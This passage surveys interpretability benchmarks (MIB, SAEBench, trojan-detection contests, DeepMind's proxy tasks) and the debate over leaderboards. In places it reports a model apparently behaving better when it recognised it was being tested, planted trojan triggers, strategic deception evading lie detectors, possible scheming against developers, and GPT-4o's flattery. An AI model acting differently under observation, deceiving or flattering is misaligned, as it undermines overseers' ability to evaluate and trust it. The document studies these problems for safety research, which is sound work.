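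MIB includes a model of this kind and scores methods on it by AUC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one outside it. The table compares two versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. One version replaces activations with their average, and the other replaces them with activations from a contrasting prompt and uses a more careful gradient estimate.

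| Method | AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on "Mary and John", GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Careful patching with contrasting prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Patching with averages did better on the known circuit, but the more careful version had a better CMD in 10 of the 11 settings with ordinary language models. The known circuit may be unlike the circuits that ordinary training produces, or CMD may favour circuits that imitate a model's behaviour without matching its mechanism. Nobody can tell which from these results, because the true circuits in the ordinary models are unknown. The difference in AUC may also be partly chance, since it comes from a single constructed model on which random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

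A network trained to follow a tidy program may also be easier to interpret than one that learned a task without that constraint, because in an ordinary model several components may do the same job and one component may do several. Success on known circuits is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement. There is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it can't recover a circuit built to be clean, and even a method that succeeds still needs to be tested on ordinary models.

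### Trojan-discovery competitions

A trojan is a planted response to a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier with a trojan might label any picture containing a certain sticker as a fish. Organisers can give entrants the network, keep the trigger secret and see who finds it. This tests discovery more directly than a circuit benchmark, because the entrants don't know what the answer looks like.

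The NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted trojan-detection competitions in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 contest, entrants received a language model and a list of harmful outputs, and had to find the text that triggered each one. The leading teams nearly always found text that produced the output, but it was rarely the trigger the organisers had planted.

Those teams succeeded if the purpose of the search was to learn whether a model can be made to misbehave, but not if it was to learn what was done to the model in training. The organisers knew which triggers they had planted, but not every other text that would have the same effect, so a score based only on the planted triggers would count any other working trigger as a failure.

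Secret trojans protect well against tuning to known answers, but only until the organisers publish the triggers. The network then becomes a development example, and the organisers have to plant new trojans. A trojan is also an unusually sharp association, since one trigger leads to one response. A habit such as flattery has no single trigger, so a tool that finds trojans may not help find it.

### A protocol that combines the protections

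A hypothetical suite for SAEs can show how these protections might work together and what drawbacks they would have. The suite tests how well concepts can be detected from a few latents. Developers upload finished SAEs, and the organisers run the tests.

| Part of the suite | Rule | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Public development set | 40 concepts that anyone may use without limit | None by itself, but it gives developers no reason to tune on the hidden tasks |
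| Hidden tasks | 36 unrelated concepts from separate sources, with 1,000 test examples each | Tuning to familiar concepts |
| Limited submissions | 20 a year across all teams, with a yes-or-no answer to each | Repeated attempts on the hidden tasks |
| Scheduled replacement | Each year, 12 hidden concepts become public and 12 new ones replace them | Leaks and gradual overfitting |
| Checks by the organisers | A well-tuned older SAE, ordinary probes, and artificial data with known features | Weak baselines and invalid metrics |

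The organisers answer "yes" to a submission only if its SAE beats the best one so far by a fixed margin, as in the Ladder. After three yeses, they give no more answers until the next replacement.

The margin depends on how much leads vary. With the same invented figures as before (three points of variation between concepts, and 10 per cent of examples on which only one SAE is right), the variance of the measured lead on one concept is 0.03² + 0.10/1,000 = 0.001, so with 36 independent concepts

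standard error of the average lead = √(0.001/36) ≈ 0.53 points

For one comparison planned in advance, a lead of 1.96 × 0.53, or about 1.0 points, would be convincing at the 95 per cent level. For 20 planned comparisons, the required lead rises to about 1.6 points.

But teams will use earlier answers to decide what to submit next. After t answers, of which at most two were yeses, there are 1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 possible sequences of answers. Summing over t = 0 to 19 gives 1,350. If the teams' choices depend on the hidden data only through these answers, the organisers need to protect against 1,350 possible comparisons, which requires a margin of about 4.1 standard errors, or 2.2 points.

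Many small but real improvements would therefore not count in the suite. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 170 independent concepts. The larger version of sparse probing has only 113 datasets, and some of those are closely related. A developer could still report a half-point improvement on the public set, where readers would know that it might reflect tuning.

The yearly replacement also lets the organisers test for overfitting. They keep every submitted SAE, so they can score old SAEs on the 12 new concepts and compare their leads there with their leads on the 12 retired concepts. The standard error of the difference between the two leads is about 1.3 points, so a single year would reveal only large inflation in the leads on retired concepts. Pooling four replacements would halve the standard error.

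Publishing the retired concepts lets outsiders repeat the organisers' calculations. In the 2025 competition, this would have let anyone rerun the baselines on the private questions and settle whether the best existing method scored 1.15 or 1.61.

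## Whether leaderboards help or harm interpretability research

Hidden tasks and limited submissions can make a leaderboard's scores more trustworthy, but researchers disagree about whether interpretability should have leaderboards. Supporters argue that without shared tests, nobody can tell whether a new method improves on an old one. Critics reply that researchers don't yet know what to measure, so competition will draw effort towards whatever is easy to score. The two camps overlap. Some of the strongest advocates of objective tests don't propose leaderboards, and a prominent defender of complete reverse engineering wants researchers to compete on metrics.

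### The case for a common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". With their own benchmark, MIB, they claim that a method should locate the parts of a network behind a task or concept and confirm the location by intervening on those parts. They intend MIB's leaderboards to encourage progress and to show users which methods currently work best.

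Their first results support the idea that a common test can expose a weakness. They compared SAE latents with neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. In each case, the software learned which latents or neurons to swap in the causal variable test. Distributed alignment search, which learns its own directions from labelled examples, served as an upper reference point. The table gives some success rates, averaged over layers:

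| Variable and model | SAE latents | Neurons | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an easy science question, Gemma-2 | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Position of the right answer, Llama-3.1 | 55% | 69% | 74% |
| Digit to carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 38% | 47% | 54% |
| A city's country, Gemma-2 | 49% | 53% | 57% |

Neurons had a higher average than SAEs in all 16 comparisons. Even when each method was judged by its best layer, SAEs led in only three, by one point each time. A paper that compared SAEs only with other SAEs could not have shown this.

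In SAEBench, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents clearly beat probes on the same number of raw activation values. The results are compatible because SAEBench's probes detect a concept from a few latents, while MIB's test changes a variable using as many latents as necessary. But a reader who saw only one suite could draw the wrong general conclusion about SAEs.

### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

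In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for regular but less formal testing. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of that year, because a better reconstruction score did not show what the SAE could be used for.

The team then turned to proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. SAEs did well at suggesting hypotheses that researchers had not thought of. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors did better. The team cut back its work on SAEs as a result.

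Nanda's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. In tests for misaligned behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate of zero, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated a direction for this awareness from contrasting prompts:

v = activations on "you're in a test" − activations on "you are talking to a real user"

When the DeepMind team subtracted v from the model's activations during the tests, the failure rate rose to about 8 per cent. The original score had stopped tracking the behaviour it was meant to measure, and a simple interpretability method revealed this. The new figure is also uncertain, because subtracting v could have caused some of the failures if v also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, although the team thinks this unlikely.

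The team's other examples of proxy tasks include finding a planted model's hidden goal and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later ran a test much like the second and found that white-box tools did not improve the predictions. A proxy task can also be a single prediction that follows from a researcher's hypothesis.

The team wants researchers to replace any of these tasks once it stops tracking the goal, whereas a leaderboard has to keep its tasks fixed for a while so that scores are comparable. The team's argument therefore supports frequent testing, but not necessarily a public ranking.

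The team also accepts that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways their proxy could fail and to test their methods on different data.

People who accept proxy tasks still disagree about which ones to use. The DeepMind team prefers problems that arise in capable current models, because results from artificial models may depend on quirks of how somebody built them. A comment on its proposal, *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, argues that artificial models are often better stand-ins for future systems, which may know when they are being tested and may scheme against their developers. Today's natural problems don't much resemble that behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* supports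 the team's worry, since the way researchers planted a habit strongly affected whether tools could find it. But researchers can't study natural examples of a behaviour that no current model shows.

### How to notice that a proxy has failed

In 2026, critics pointed out that the DeepMind team tells researchers to check their proxies but does not explain how to tell when one has stopped working. This is a serious gap, because researchers use proxies when they can't measure the goal.

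One partial answer is to run a more expensive test, closer to the goal, from time to time and compare the gains:

transfer = gain on the expensive test / gain on the proxy

Suppose the first few lie detectors gain 10 points on the proxy and 6 points on realistic cases of deception, a transfer ratio of 0.6. Later detectors gain another 10 points on the proxy but only 1 on the realistic cases, so the ratio falls to 0.1. The proxy may have stopped being useful, or the remaining realistic cases may simply be harder. Reading the failures would help show which. The set of realistic cases would need protection from overfitting too.

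*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines that include checking benchmarks against real use. If a steering method did well on a benchmark, researchers should record whether the benchmark proved representative once people used the method in safety-critical settings. If it did not, they should retest the method on more realistic benchmarks. The paper also recommends discarding any guideline that proves arbitrary. These checks would build a record of which tests to trust, but too slowly to catch a rare and serious failure before deployment.

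Checking also costs money, which weakens the claim that simple tools are a shortcut. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that such tools only move the work of understanding from application to validation. A developer can train a deception probe on a few examples without knowing how the model represents deception. But if they don't know why the probe works, they have little basis for predicting where it will fail, so they have to test it in many more situations.

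### The case for caution

In most of machine learning, researchers can use a benchmark to catch careless reasoning. Even if their explanation of why a new image classifier should work is poor, its accuracy on labelled photographs will show whether it does. Critics of leaderboards argue that interpretability researchers have copied machine learning's habit of quick experiments without having an equally reliable test to correct them.

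A 2017 study shows that a wrong analysis can look convincing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor whose workings are completely known. They disabled parts of the chip and measured how its activity varied. The analyses produced plausible patterns but did not reveal how the processor works.

Olah and Jermyn, two Anthropic researchers, warned in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that a paper can measure a metric rigorously without establishing that the metric tracks the property of interest. Their own team made this mistake when it tried training SAEs with a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as a latent becomes more active. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers inspected the features, they realised that the statistics were misleading. Olah and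 Jermyn conclude that researchers in a young field should start with close inspection and develop metrics from it.

Other researchers object to choosing projects by their expected benefit, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used. The DeepMind team agrees that some people should do open-ended research, but suggests that these researchers pause after about two weeks to look for an objective task that could confirm their findings.

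Leo Gao of OpenAI also defends ambitious research, but supports metrics. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argues that researchers should try to understand networks completely and test their explanations more strictly. One test replaces a feature's real activations with the values that its written description predicts, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activations that should not matter if the explanation is right.

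According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A leaderboard for the strictest tests would therefore show zero for every method. It would also give researchers a reason to avoid those tests, since a more rigorous paper would report less impressive results. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more.

Gao cites much smaller explanations as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models that researchers trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show how much the methods themselves have improved.

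One objection in the replies is that complete understanding is impossible, because a network absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before, their goal is hard to distinguish from the DeepMind team's.

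### Better filtering or misdirected effort

The history of SAEs supports both sides. Comparisons with simple baselines corrected an overly favourable view of SAEs, and the DeepMind team changed its plans. But researchers had earlier put effort into competing on reconstruction, a metric of uncertain usefulness. They didn't need a formal leaderboard to do this, because they could compare their curves with those in earlier papers. Refusing to build leaderboards therefore doesn't protect a field from Goodhart's law.

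MIB's low scores for SAEs could misdirect effort in another way. Its organisers specify every task or variable in advance, so a tool earns no credit for helping researchers notice something unexpected. Researchers who want to change a known variable should take the low scores seriously, but the scores are much less informative for those looking for unknown causes of a model's behaviour.

Critics of the DeepMind approach fear that research will narrow in a similar way. Tools that use a model's activations take more work than prompting, but have to compete with it on the same task. If funding and attention follow the results, only research that beat prompting will survive, even if researchers learned more about the model from other work. Tests based on predictions reduce this problem, because a researcher can earn credit for a surprising and correct prediction without improving the model. Part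 of the problem remains, because a good guess from the model's visible behaviour may earn the same credit.

### Selection without a benchmark

Researchers who avoid benchmarks still have to choose which results to show, so they could cherry-pick. Olah and Jermyn answer this objection with what they call the "signal of structure". When Robert Hooke drew cells seen through a microscope in the 17th century, the pattern was too detailed to be noise or a flaw in the lens. It would have been convincing even if he had left out hundreds of dull specimens.

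A short calculation shows when this defence works. If chance produces an equally striking example with probability p, and a researcher inspects N independent cases, then

P(at least one striking example by chance) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 200 independent cases has a 1 per cent chance of looking good by chance, the probability that at least one will is 87 per cent, so one good example is weak evidence. The probability falls to 0.02 per cent if the chance for each case is one in a million, and searching through 200 cases then hardly weakens the evidence.

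But p is only small if the pattern could not have come from another source. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network. Some of these maps look highly structured mainly because the original image does. SAE latents carry a similar risk because the text that activates them has its own patterns. Korznikov and colleagues found some high-scoring latents even in SAEs with random encoder directions. A few clear latents are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned well.

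Examples picked by a researcher also can't show how common something is. If a paper presents five clear latents from a set of 200, readers learn that clear latents exist, but they can't tell whether the researcher found five or 150. Drawing latents at random and reporting how many were clear would solve this without a leaderboard. A benchmark makes such counting routine, but its organisers still choose what to include. MIB, for example, leaves out tasks that a model performs badly, so readers can learn little from its results about how models fail.

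### Eight scores instead of one rank

SAEBench reports eight scores partly because its metrics have different scales and noise levels. Suppose SAE A leads SAE B by 0.06 on SCR but trails by 0.02 on loss recovered. If w is the weight on loss recovered and 1 − w the weight on SCR, then B wins overall when

0.02w > 0.06(1 − w)

which means w must be above 0.75. Nothing in the data determines the right weight. Someone who wants to remove a bias would choose A, and someone who wants to preserve the model's predictions might choose B.

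The drawback is that eight scores eliminate very few designs if a design is ruled out only when a rival beats it on all eight. If the metrics are independent, a design has a 1 in 256 chance of beating an equally good rival on every metric. Among seven equally good designs, each has at most a 6 in 256 chance, about 2 per cent, of being eliminated, so on average more than 6.8 of the seven would remain. Correlated metrics would eliminate more, but SAEBench's results show the same difficulty. Other designs beat ReLU SAEs on five of the eight metrics, yet ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best at probing with one latent.

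Separate scores also leave room for selective reporting, and they don't cover everything of value. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the suite may miss insights researchers gain from studying latents by hand. Comparing different kinds of method is harder still, and adding more scores doesn't make them comparable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers judge SAEs by measures such as reconstruction and sparsity, but circuit methods by faithfulness, coverage or the compute they require.

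### Four uses of a benchmark

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every benchmark as a ranking. The same test may be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

| Use | Example | Decision it informs | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | CE-Bench, as a cheap check before fuller tests | Which candidates to drop | Good methods rarely fail |
| Diagnosis | SAEBench's feature absorption score | What to repair | A bad score points to a particular fault |
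| Ranking | MIB's leaderboards | Which method to use | Small leads are real and carry over to the user's task |
| Research goal | Gao's "interpretable GPT-1", a full account of OpenAI's 2018 model | What to work on for years | A high score would amount to real understanding |

Whether SCR helps or harms research depends on how it is used. In Chanin's audit, it could filter out an SAE with a broken decoder but could not reliably rank similar designs. Trying to raise SCR scores could do harm, because worse SAEs tended to score higher on artificial data when 500 latents were ablated.

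The timing of a test matters too. According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey, who leads related work at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not especially helpful during the research. A task used only to confirm results works like a held-out set, but researchers may spend months on an idea that an early test would have ruled out.

### Evidence of benefit or harm

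If benchmarks help, they should change researchers' decisions in ways that improve results outside the benchmarks. Matryoshka SAEs are the best case to examine. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They used a version of the Matryoshka loss, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that this loss reduces feature absorption, so evidence about absorption influenced a large public release.

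Not all the credit belongs to SAEBench, because researchers had described absorption before its release. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda also worked on both projects, so adoption by a team with no connection to the benchmark would be stronger evidence of its influence.

*Learning Multi Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reported in December 2024 that two groups had independently developed the Matryoshka SAE design and chosen the same name for it. This form of replication makes it less likely that the gains depended on one team's choices, although two groups that rely on similar proxies can make the same mistake.

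McDougall and colleagues found a use for Matryoshka SAEs that SAEBench doesn't test. Training an SAE across several layers takes a lot of compute, so they initialized it from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Matryoshka training puts the most general latents first, so they could take the first group from each layer and skip later latents that closely matched ones already chosen. This benefit comes from the order of the latents and doesn't show that they are easier to interpret.

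Results that matter to people outside interpretability would be more persuasive. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for examining image classifiers to build one that set a new standard on ImageNet. Potts contrasts this with the excessive flattery that users noticed in GPT-4o in 2025. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed that problem without examining the model's internal mechanisms. Potts wants more methods that lead directly to better models, but accepts that this could narrow the field's mission.

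Harm is harder to observe, because researchers may never retest a promising method that they abandoned after a low score. They could look for it by measuring the share of papers that include a test outside the popular suites. Suppose that share falls from 30 to 15 per cent for SAE papers after SAEBench appears, but only from 30 to 27 per cent for papers on a technique with no popular suite. The extra fall of 12 points would suggest that the suite had narrowed what SAE researchers test. To show that this did harm, researchers would also need to retest low-scoring methods on the tasks they had stopped using.
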